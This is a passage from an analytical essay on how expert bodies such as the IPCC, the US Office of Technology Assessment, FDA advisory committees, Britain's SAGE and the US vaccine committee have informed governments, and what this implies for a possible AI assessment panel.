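India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that most strongly want the reports on effects and mitigation to come after the stocktake, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". Bomzan, writing for the Third World Network, gives two reasons for the delay. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so they would otherwise have less than three years, and some governments object to "politicising" the science by fitting it to a diplomatic calendar. Both concerns are reasonable, but the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028,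 so even on the fastest timetable only the physical science report would be ready for it. The other two could inform only the political talks that follow.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called that statement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions. If Skea was right, the reports will probably come too late for the stocktake.

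The dispute over the report's date is indirect evidence that the reports matter. Governments on both sides would have little reason to spend six meetings on the date unless they thought having the approved report in time would affect the talks. The dispute also shows a drawback of government involvement that a comparison of drafts with final texts would miss. The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few governments can delay a report without contesting its text.

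### Limits of the comparison with AI

The IPCC has been most accurate about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases. The physics stays the same whatever people do after reading a report, and modellers can calculate the response for any level of emissions. The IPCC's record is much weaker on future emissions, which depend on technology, economics and politics. Most of the older models in Hausfather and colleagues' study overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be in the air, and the scenarios in the latest mitigation report underestimated emissions soon after publication. Forecasts of AI progress and harm are more like these emissions forecasts than like the physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a system will be able to do, or will try to do, once its developers train it with more computing power.

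Scientists can also measure temperature and sea level in much the same way for decades, so a projection from 1996 still has a clear meaning today. But AI tests become obsolete quickly. Scores on FrontierMath, for example, rose so fast in 2026 that almost nothing is left to forecast on that test. An AI panel that wanted a track record like the IPCC's would have to choose quantities that will still be meaningful in twenty years, such as losses from cybercrime.

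The IPCC's cycle is far too long for AI, but government approval accounts for little of it. The approval session lasts about a week, while drafting and review take years. An AI panel could in principle submit a short text to governments for approval every few months. But the dispute over the IPCC's timetable suggests that delegates could use every session to cause delay.

Climate scientists work mostly from published research and from measurements that many countries make independently. But the companies that build advanced AI own much of the evidence about it, including records of failed tests and of incidents in their own systems. An AI panel that, like the IPCC, assessed mainly published work would be slow to learn about a serious problem, even if its authors were careful.

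Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few are home to the leading AI developers. Line-by-line approval would let the governments of those countries delete findings about their own companies. Other governments could also veto findings that favoured the leading developers.

Errors of caution may also do more harm in AI than in climate science. The IPCC underestimated ice loss by the equivalent of about 2 cm of sea-level rise over 30 years, and the error grew slowly enough for later authors to notice and correct it. If an AI panel left out a dangerous capability because its members could not agree how likely it was, governments might have only months to prepare, and the next report could come too late.

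## What did technology assessment offices contribute, and why did the American one close?

Like the IPCC, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for politicians who disagreed with each other. Governments must agree on every sentence of an IPCC summary, but OTA set out several possible policies with their likely effects and left the choice to Congress, without asking for agreement on a conclusion. Congress created OTA in 1972 and stopped its funding in 1995, even though both parties had come to respect it.

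The idea for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came from Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman who wanted early warning of the harm that new technologies might do. Many members had a more immediate reason to vote for it: expertise would give Congress more power relative to the president, who could call on scientists throughout the government while Congress had few of its own. One Republican supporter complained that legislators were "constantly outmanned and outgunned". Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, concludes that this rivalry with the president was the most important factor in OTA's creation.

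### From request to report

OTA's own account, *The Assessment Process*, describes how a study came about:

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for it, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party.
2. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, decided whether it should go ahead.
3. OTA's staff chose an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times. The staff wanted a wide range of views and made no attempt to get the panel to agree.
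4. The staff did the research and wrote the report, with help from contractors.
5. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board authorised its release.

By the early 1990s, a typical assessment by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took 18 months and cost $500,000 (Tudor and Warner, 2019, *The Congressional Futures Office*). OTA had about 140 permanent staff and produced about 750 reports and papers in all.

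OTA's 1993 study of the drug industry shows what the method could do. Critics accused drug companies of profiteering from government research, while the companies cited the cost and risk of developing new medicines. OTA put economists, activists and company officials on the same panel. The report took neither side, but it found that government laboratories had no way of protecting the public's investment in new drugs.

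The National Academies, which also advise Congress, usually require their committees to reach a consensus and make recommendations. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, later worked there. According to *Science and Congress*, a history in The New Atlantis, he said that organisers sometimes design these committees to exclude people with conflicting views. OTA could invite people who disagreed with each other because it didn't need them to agree. Some legislators found the resulting lists of options frustrating, and one told the New York Times that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead.

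### Many masters

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that OTA stayed neutral because of the structure of Congress. The office answered to two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees with opposing aims. Helping one side would have made enemies on the other, so OTA avoided taking sides in order to survive. Experts who work for a president answer to one person and gain by helping that person's cause, so on this view the same experts might have behaved differently in the White House.

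OTA's early years are a problem for the theory. The law gave the office an evenly divided board, but several board members placed their own aides on its staff. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat who had championed OTA, chaired its board for the first two years and again in 1977. That May, Daddario resigned as OTA's first director, amid reports that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for an aide. Both men denied it. A week later, a Republican called OTA a "one-man operation" and quit the board.

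The next director, Russell Peterson, ended the patronage. One senator privately threatened to halve OTA's budget if he went ahead. Peterson recalled replying that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. Answering to many legislators thus seems to have encouraged neutrality only once none of them could choose the staff.

Peterson also wanted OTA to look further ahead. He drew up a list of priorities, such as water and food supply, with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. Committee chairs thought this would take resources from the studies they wanted, and he resigned in 1979, after less than a year and a half. His successor, John Gibbons, put the committees' requests first, and the office became what Kunkle calls "more of an information agency" than an early-warning system.

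OTA's reputation then rose much as Bimber's theory predicts. Reppert (1988), in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, reported that OTA had largely overcome conservative suspicions. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution, found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. But the two parties OTA served were never equally powerful. Democrats controlled the House until January 1995, OTA's last year, so for nearly all of OTA's existence they chaired every House committee that could ask for a study. Tudor and Warner also report that about a quarter of the studies went to committees chaired by members of OTA's own board.

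### Missile defence and the polygraph

In April 1984 OTA published a paper on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Its author was Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became defense secretary. He wrote that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis of public expectation". The Pentagon said the paper was technically flawed and asked OTA to withdraw it, but OTA refused. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that political considerations might be influencing the office.

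Carter's judgement has held up. Four decades later, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. This is imperfect evidence that he was right, because OTA's work may have helped cause the outcome. A third report, in 1988, concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles, and Democrats in Congress used it to scale back the programme. But the United States has kept spending heavily on missile defence, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain why nobody has built a near-perfect shield.

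Carter wrote OTA's most controversial paper without the usual advisory panel or formal input from interested parties. According to The New Atlantis, OTA's full assessment a year later, which had both, was more thorough and balanced but more equivocal. The procedure that made OTA's work acceptable may also have made its conclusions less clear, though two reports aren't enough to establish this.

OTA's 1983 review of the polygraph, or lie detector, is the clearest case of an accurate analysis that influenced a law. OTA relied on existing research and did no experiments of its own. It found that polygraphs used in criminal investigations detect lies better than chance but make a significant number of errors. It found no scientific support for using them to screen employees.

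A lie detection test can be useful with suspects but nearly useless for screening employees, because liars are much rarer among them. Suppose the test catches 90% of liars and wrongly fails 10% of truthful people. If 50 of 100 suspects are lying, 45 liars and 5 truthful people fail, so nine in ten of those who fail are liars. Now suppose an employer tests 1,000 workers, ten of whom are hiding a theft. Nine thieves fail, but so do 99 innocent people, so only one in twelve of those who fail is a thief.

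In 1988 Congress put strict limits on employers' use of polygraphs, based "in no small part" on OTA's findings, according to The New Atlantis. In 2003 a National Academies committee reviewed the research again and agreed with OTA on both points. We can't know whether Congress would have passed the law without the report. But the law would have been much harder to defend if OTA had found that screening worked, so the finding probably mattered to the decision.

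### Savings and influence

OTA's defenders also credited it with saving the government money. In 1995 Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on its board, told the Senate that one study had saved $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions. This is plausible, because OTA had examined a specific purchase and found that the agency had not thought enough about how it would use the machines. Grassley also said that OTA's warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government programme to make fuel from coal and shale, had helped to save $60 billion. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, calculate that this saving alone would have paid for OTA "for several thousand years". They credit OTA with the whole sum, although falling oil prices had already weakened the case for the programme.

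Some of OTA's findings are hard to check because they came with broad conditions. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Peter Blair, a former assistant director who ran OTA's energy programme, recalls a study of whether the electricity system would break down if Congress let power companies compete. OTA answered that competition was technically workable if the government introduced it carefully. Blair counts this as successful foresight. Competition did spread, but California had blackouts in 2000 and 2001 after opening its market. Supporters of the study can cite the states where the change went well as proof that OTA was right, and blame California's blackouts on a lack of care.

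Research on Congress suggests that successes like the polygraph review were unusual. *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (Weiss, 1989) draws on interviews with committee staff and finds that they used analysis mainly for political advantage, which is close to what Boswell calls substantiating use. Staff also took analysis seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis* (Patashnik, 2019) says empirical studies have uniformly found that policy analysis has little independent effect on legislators' decisions, though Patashnik thinks critics expect too much of Congress. Looking only at votes can also understate OTA's benefit, since it sometimes persuaded committees to drop a bad bill.

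### OTA's review of its own work

In 1992 and 1993 five staff members reviewed 18 of OTA's reports and asked congressional staff and outside experts for their views. Their internal report, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), records near-universal agreement that OTA was the best organisation of its kind, or close to it. It also lists serious weaknesses:

- Seven of the 18 reports had lapses of objectivity, and one was so one-sided that it seemed open to a charge of "outright advocacy".
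- Seven contained explicit or implicit recommendations. Blair maintains that OTA made none after its first assessment.
- About eight contained little or no analysis of the options they offered, such as their cost or chance of success.
- Reports took an average of 24 months.

The weak analysis of options is the most damaging finding, because OTA presented options instead of giving advice. Project directors most often developed these options by brainstorming or by "sitting and thinking". Only a few of the reports included an option for reducing the federal government's role. This is partly to be expected in reports written for a national legislature, but it helps explain why conservatives could see a liberal bias in them even though they made no recommendations.

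The reviewers also gave higher marks to the 13 reports about an existing problem than to the five about the effects of a technology. They suggested that analysts may find existing problems easier to understand than future ones. The evidence is weak, because there were only 18 reports and the office's own managers chose them, but it is relevant to whether the office could give the early warning that Daddario had wanted.

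### Nobody seems to have scored the forecasts

The review judged how well OTA argued but didn't check whether its predictions came true. No later study appears to have checked them across OTA's reports. The management writer Peter Drucker had predicted that OTA would be "a fiasco", and other early critics held that nobody can know the long-term effects of new technologies. Researchers could test that objection against two decades of OTA reports, but they have largely not done so.

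Official technology forecasts from other periods offer only scattered evidence of accuracy. In 1937 a US government committee identified air conditioning, plastics and television as inventions that needed attention. All three became very important, but critics have pointed out that the committee missed nuclear power and antibiotics. A few famous hits and misses are weak evidence of accuracy, because readers remember the striking ones. A fair test would involve listing every prediction in a set of reports before checking the results.

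Such checks are possible when forecasts contain numbers and dates. The US Energy Information Administration regularly compares its old projections of energy prices and consumption with what happened. Many of OTA's findings would be harder to check, because it usually described what might follow from each policy option, and Congress adopted at most one of them. Researchers who ask experts for probabilities about AI have avoided much of this difficulty by writing questions with definite answers.

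### Why Congress closed it

In the 1994 elections Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of the congressional budget. Closing it would save little money but would let the new leaders say they had abolished a whole agency.

Testimony from the Heritage Foundation is the best evidence that the cut was symbolic. In April 1995 its representative, David Mason, told a House committee that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies. He still recommended abolishing it, to give Republicans the moral authority to make deep cuts elsewhere. This was almost the reverse of Boswell's legitimizing use of expertise, because the party's leaders hoped to gain standing by visibly giving it up. They seem to have gained little, since much of the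 press treated the closure as short-sighted.

Partisan resentment probably made Republican leaders readier to choose OTA for closure, but it can't explain the Democratic votes to close it. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes the closure to a partisan grudge. Many Republicans still resented the missile defence reports, and the House speaker, Newt Gingrich, described OTA as a bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats. But Blair doubts that missile defence was the main cause. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican who had criticised OTA's missile defence work in 1988, defended the office in 1995. Some Democrats wanted to close it, including Senator Harry Reid, who called it "a luxury".

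Critics also complained that reports were slow, a problem OTA's own review had also found. Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee, said that OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". Slowness alone doesn't explain the closure well, because the National Academies often took longer and Congress kept using them. Another complaint was that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Yet when Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed cutting OTA's budget by about a third and moving the rest into the Congressional Research Service, the attempt failed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a Senate committee's objection that the two bodies worked too differently to merge.

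Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* argues that neutrality made OTA dispensable, because staying out of controversy left it with few enemies but also no constituency. It suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. This is doubtful, because the Democratic Study Group, an openly partisan research body for liberal members, lost its public funding in the same upheaval in 1995. An office that had sided with Republicans might have survived that year, but it would first have had to survive two decades of Democratic control of the House.

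OTA's sister agencies also aimed to be neutral, and all of them survived. Graves and Schuman give their staff numbers.

| Agency | Main work for Congress | Staff in 1994 | Staff later |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office | Audits of federal programmes | 4,572 | 3,677 (1996) |
| Congressional Research Service | Quick answers for any member | 835 | 729 (1996) |
| Congressional Budget Office | Cost estimates for bills | 218 | 235 (2015) |
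| OTA | Long studies for committees | 143 (limit on permanent staff) | 0 |

Members needed the other agencies for routine work. Budget procedure calls for cost estimates, and any member could put a question to the Congressional Research Service. OTA served mainly committee chairs, and Bimber observes that its role in policymaking was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of the other agencies. According to Blair, about a third of the members were new after the 1994 elections, and most of them didn't know what OTA was. Neutrality left OTA with no party to defend it, which seems to have been dangerous only because too few members used the office and would notice that it was gone.

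### Offices that survived

Critics of OTA also argued that its air of objectivity hid value judgements, and that its panels heard from organised interests more than from ordinary citizens. Some European offices have tried to address both problems by involving the public directly. In the 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, developed the consensus conference. About fifteen citizens with no special knowledge study a technology, question experts in public to get the facts, and write a statement of what they themselves think matters.

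Fifteen people can't represent a country statistically, and the need for a joint statement can hide disagreement, as it can among experts. Public involvement also doesn't guarantee an office's survival. The Danish board stopped being a state body in 2012 and continues as an independent foundation. TA-SWISS, which advises the Swiss parliament, adopted a version of the method in the late 1990s and still operates.

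Some of OTA's work passed to the General Accounting Office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2002 GAO ran a trial assessment of biometric technology for border control, with advice from 35 outside experts. It had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 people to as many as 140.

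The technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is harder to abolish as a symbolic gesture because it is part of a large agency that Congress needs for other reasons. But most of GAO's work consists of auditing existing programmes, and its assessments can be slow to start. Tudor and Warner cite a Senate aide who asked GAO for a study of facial recognition, learned that finding staff for it would take six to eight months, and was researching the subject alone in the meantime.

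GAO's assessments of AI have covered drug development, medical diagnosis and, in April 2025, the environmental and human effects of generative AI. The 2025 report offered policy options, as OTA's had. It also found that firm conclusions about the risks were hard to reach, partly because developers did not disclose some key technical information. OTA had faced similar reluctance from government agencies, but Blair recalls that it could turn to its board members, many of whom chaired committees that could subpoena the information.

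## When do governments and the public follow expert advice?

The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress options rather than recommendations, so nobody can count how often legislators took its advice. It is easier to count how often the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, follows advice. Before ruling on a drug, the agency can put questions to an advisory committee made up mostly of outside specialists. The committee discusses the evidence in public and usually votes, but the FDA is free to ignore the result.

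### Votes on new drugs

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) reviewed the records of all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of these meetings, the committee voted on whether the agency should approve a new drug; 149 of the votes favoured approval, 66 opposed it and four were tied. The researchers then checked what the FDA had done within a year of each vote and by the end of November 2022.

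| Committee's vote | FDA's ruling matched after one year | FDA's ruling matched by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a committee replaced when it reconsidered the same drug. With other decisions included, such as new uses for existing drugs and safety warnings, the FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88%.

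*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, seems to differ from Daval and colleagues' final count. In the 2019 study, the FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time and was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases. In Daval and colleagues' count, the FDA was usually more lenient when it departed from advice on new drugs, with 20 of 25 departures being approvals after a vote against.

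Much of the conflict comes from when the researchers stopped counting. One year after the votes in the newer study, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that the committees favoured and approved 8 that they opposed, so 73% of its departures were stricter than the advice, almost the same share as in the older study. After that, companies had time to run more trials, and the FDA went on approving drugs from both groups. The median approval after a negative vote took more than 700 days, compared with 74 days after a favourable one. Some of the approvals after negative votes may have rested on evidence that the committee had never seen, so they didn't necessarily overrule it. But the FDA seldom called the advisers back to review the new evidence.

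Much of the 88% agreement between the committees and the FDA would be expected by chance, because both said yes to most drugs. In the final count, the committees favoured 71% of the new drugs and the FDA approved 78%. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 62% of drugs (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22).

The agreement beyond that level needn't come from the advice either. The FDA's own reviewers and the committee read the same trial results, so they would often reach the same conclusion even if they never spoke. Daval and colleagues give three possible explanations, all of which would produce the same table: the advisers often convince the agency, they correctly anticipate what it was already going to do, or the agency sets up the committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

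To tell whether a committee's vote influences the FDA, researchers would need to know what the agency would have done after the opposite vote. They could get closer to this by asking the agency's reviewers to write down a recommendation before each meeting and counting how often it changed afterwards. They could also compare drugs that narrowly won a vote with drugs that narrowly lost. The evidence for a drug that wins by 7 to 6 is probably about as good as for one that loses by 6 to 7, so a big difference in approval rates would suggest that the vote itself matters. The 2019 study found only that the FDA departed from advice more often when the committee was divided. This could be because the agency gives more weight to strong advice, or because it finds the same cases difficult as the committee does.

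A yes-or-no vote also leaves out much of what the advisers know. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* draws on transcripts from 2008 to 2022 in which cancer specialists explained their votes and described struggling to choose. An agency can learn from those explanations even when it ignores the vote, but an agreement rate would not measure that learning.

The FDA also uses the votes to defend its decisions. For example, it cited a committee's support when it authorised a Covid-19 vaccine for children. Going against a committee can provoke a backlash. In June 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although ten of the eleven advisers had voted against it, and several of them resigned in protest, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

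An agency can avoid going against expert advice by not asking for it. The FDA held 50 meetings of its drug committees in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. The share of approved drugs that it had first sent to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. The agency's vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer vaccine for the general population, and a few months later it authorised the dose without consulting them again.

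*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, takes Daval and colleagues' results to mean that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids them before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. This may be true, but the data cover meetings, votes and rulings, not motives. Daval and colleagues mention more ordinary possible explanations, such as the cost of preparing a meeting and the disruption of the pandemic. Whatever the reason, the decline affects how we can interpret the agreement rate, because an agency that consults experts only where it expects their support could follow nearly all the advice it gets and hardly ever be constrained by it.

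### "Following the science" in Britain

In the spring of 2020, British ministers gave daily press conferences alongside scientists or doctors and repeatedly said they were following the science. Much of their scientific advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes in a crisis. Its members were mainly specialists in epidemics, public health and human behaviour.

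In *The return of the expert*, Boswell (2020) identified all three uses of expertise. The government badly needed good advice, because anyone could compare Britain's death rate with other countries' daily. It also wanted to look competent, and people on different sides of the argument quoted scientists against each other. Boswell added a use that earlier theory had not stressed, which was advice as an "insurance policy". If deaths rose too fast, ministers could say the scientists had been wrong. Boswell warned that this would erode the authority of science and make the politicians who tried it look weak.

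That was in April 2020, early enough to count as a forecast. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on government decisions in November 2025, after hearing 166 witnesses (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). In passages reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), it concluded that the slogan misled people into thinking ministers were acting on SAGE's advice alone. It said only that this may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some of the experts received. Boswell had expected a slower loss of authority, but the experts did take blame for decisions that were not theirs.

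Some of the blame was fair. The BBC reports that key advisers admitted to the Inquiry that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the scientists had been "wrong" to think that measures short of a lockdown could be tuned precisely enough to keep the epidemic manageable. The plan until mid-March depended on that belief. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025), the Inquiry found that the delay in ordering the first lockdown led to about 23,000 avoidable deaths. The number comes from modelling a lockdown one week earlier, so it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. Ministers and scientists share responsibility for the delay, and the slogan made it harder to work out each group's share.

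Later in the year ministers relied on the scientists much less. In August 2020 the government's Eat Out to Help Out scheme paid part of people's restaurant bills. The Inquiry found that ministers had devised it "in the absence of any scientific advice", the BBC reported. In September SAGE listed a short lockdown among the measures to consider immediately, but Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not order a second lockdown in England until November. People who had heard only the slogan could not have known that the government first shared its advisers' mistake, then did not ask them, and then did not do what they suggested.

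A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defends the SAGE system on the ground that its job is to advise, while elected politicians have to balance health against everything else. On this view, the slogan was unhelpful because it hid who was deciding. That is right, but the wording was not the only problem. The Inquiry found little evidence that decision-makers in any of the UK's four governments received substantial economic modelling, and it called the process for economic and social advice much more opaque than the one for scientific advice. Ministers weighing the harm of a lockdown against the harm of the virus had detailed expert work only on the virus.

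The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core UK decision-making and political governance* recommends that governments in a future emergency publish expert groups' minutes and technical advice on scientific, economic and social questions as early as they can. In its response, the UK Government lists among the failures of the period a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent way. If outsiders can read the advice soon after ministers do, ministers can't easily attribute their own decisions to it. Publication would help less with mistakes like those of early March, when scientists and ministers were both wrong.

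### An American committee with new members

British ministers kept the members of the group they relied on, but the US health secretary replaced the members of a vaccine committee. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, founded in 1964, recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Once the CDC adopts them, the committee's recommendations also affect what insurers pay for and which vaccines poorer children get free. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines whom President Trump had made health secretary, dismissed all 17 members and chose new ones. Kennedy argued that conflicts of interest had compromised the old committee and that replacing its members would restore public trust.

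Within weeks, the new members voted to remove thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that manufacturers now rarely use, from flu vaccines (TechTarget). In September they advised against giving children under four a combined shot for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). In December the CDC stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. It kept the recommendation only for babies whose mothers had the virus or had not been tested, and told other parents to decide with a doctor.

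The largest change came in January 2026, when the CDC cut the number of diseases that routine childhood vaccination targets from 17 to 11. The new committee had begun debating the schedule the month before, but the administration made the change without going through the usual advisory process, according to SSRS's *A new poll shows who Americans trust over the CDC*. The government had chosen the committee's members itself, but apparently didn't think it needed their approval.

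Other bodies stopped treating the federal advice as authoritative. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional association of children's doctors, continued to recommend hepatitis B vaccination within 24 hours of birth. Many states, most of them run by Democrats, stopped tying their own rules to the committee's recommendations, and some formed regional health alliances, according to slides from KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation. Idaho and Florida, by contrast, moved to reduce the vaccinations that schools require. The official advice families received now depended partly on where they lived, whereas previously there had been one national schedule.

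Medical associations also sued, and on 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act by appointing "distinctly unqualified" people. The Act requires committees like this one to be balanced. Murphy barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the votes the committee had taken under Kennedy and blocked the January schedule. The government appealed only against the ban on the appointees. At a hearing in October the chief judge of the appeals court complained that Murphy had not explained what authorised it (Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

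The ruling undid the new advice without bringing back a working committee. The committee did not meet in the months after the judgment and had cancelled two meetings by October. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quotes the former CDC director Rochelle Walensky on the questions it had yet to settle, including whether to offer babies an extra early measles shot during an outbreak. Medical societies were publishing their own guidance, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called that "a Band-Aid" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee. The infectious disease society that publishes IDSA Reporter was one of the plaintiffs and so had reason to stress the damage, but it remains true that medical societies can't decide which vaccines the federal programme for poorer children will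 cover.

The health department gave the committee a new charter in June that narrowed its role in recommending vaccines, and is taking nominations for members until the end of December. Kennedy was also seeking members for a second vaccine committee, which had last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). Without waiting for either committee, Trump signed an order in August calling for doctors to give childhood shots at separate visits.

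### Whom people trusted afterwards

Several organisations polled Americans before and after the changes. The table draws on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026), *One Year In* (2026) by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, an Axios/Ipsos poll (Axios, 2026), and a January poll by KFF (2026).

| Poll | What people said they trusted | 2025 | 2026 |
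|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | CDC information on public health | 67% (February) | 60% (February) |
| Harvard and de Beaumont | CDC health recommendations | 77% (spring) | 50% (spring) |
| Axios | The federal childhood vaccine schedule | 71% (June) | 60% (March) |
| KFF, Democrats only | CDC information on vaccines | 64% (September) | 55% (January) |

All four polls show that trust fell, by between 7 and 27 points. The range is probably due in large part to pollsters asking different questions at different times. The drop also varied by party. In the Axios poll, Democrats' trust fell from 81% to 66%, more than any other group's (Scientific American's *Americans’ trust in federal vaccine recommendations declines markedly under Trump*). KFF found that Republicans' trust in the CDC on vaccines, at 43%, had hardly changed since September.

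Annenberg's figures give reason to doubt that the dismissals caused the whole fall in confidence in the CDC. Between February 2025 and February 2026, confidence in the CDC fell by 7 points. Confidence in the FDA and in the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, fell by 5 points each, though neither sets the vaccine schedule. The two-point difference is well within the survey's margin of error, so most of the decline looks like distrust of the new health leadership in general. The CDC's figure also didn't reach its present level until December, six months after the dismissals and in the same month as the change to the hepatitis B advice, so people may have paid more attention to the advice than to who was giving it.

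Kennedy had predicted that the January change to the schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". When KFF polled people who had heard at least something about the change, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more. Even supporters of the Make America Healthy Again movement, which Kennedy leads, were split, with 28% trusting the agencies more and 27% less. People are not very reliable judges of what has changed their own minds, and many of these respondents already distrusted Kennedy, but their answers give little sign that the change won over large numbers of sceptics.

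Some of the committee's old authority seems to have passed to its critics. In an Annenberg survey of 1,650 adults, 42% said they would accept the pediatricians' academy's advice and 11% the CDC's if the two disagreed about hepatitis B shots for newborns. In the agencies themselves, 67% had confidence in the career scientists and 43% in the leaders. An official body evidently loses authority before long once people believe that someone else is writing its advice. This would be expected if approval persuades people because the body could have refused it, as Thompson argues about the UN Security Council.

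32% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whom they would believe about hepatitis B, and another 16% would accept neither side. Nearly half the public has no adviser it is ready to follow when two bodies with scientific titles contradict each other. Trust in state and local health departments also fell, though it remained well above trust in the CDC. According to PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations*, trust in state departments fell from about 80% to 66% in a year.

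People's opinion of vaccines has changed much less than their opinion of the CDC. In KFF's January poll, more than 80% of adults were confident that the polio and measles vaccines are safe for children, with little difference between the parties. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reported in November that more than seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination, although fewer than in earlier decades. But the share of adults who call childhood vaccines "very safe" dropped from 63% to 57% in the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, and about half of parents told KFF (2026) in the autumn that spacing shots out is healthier, which KFF describes as mistaken. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) also reports falling vaccination rates and a major return of measles, but rates had been slipping since the pandemic, so the new federal advice can't be the only cause.

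### Telling people what experts think

Researchers can isolate the effect of expert advice with an experiment in which they tell a random half of the participants what experts think and compare their answers with the other half's. Too much else changes between one poll and the next for polls to isolate it.

The public's response to expert advice has been tested most thoroughly on climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 10,527 people, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations. This means a typical person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message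 had no effect. It changed people's own beliefs about the climate far less, by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations (about 52% to 54% on the same comparison), and did not directly raise support for public action.

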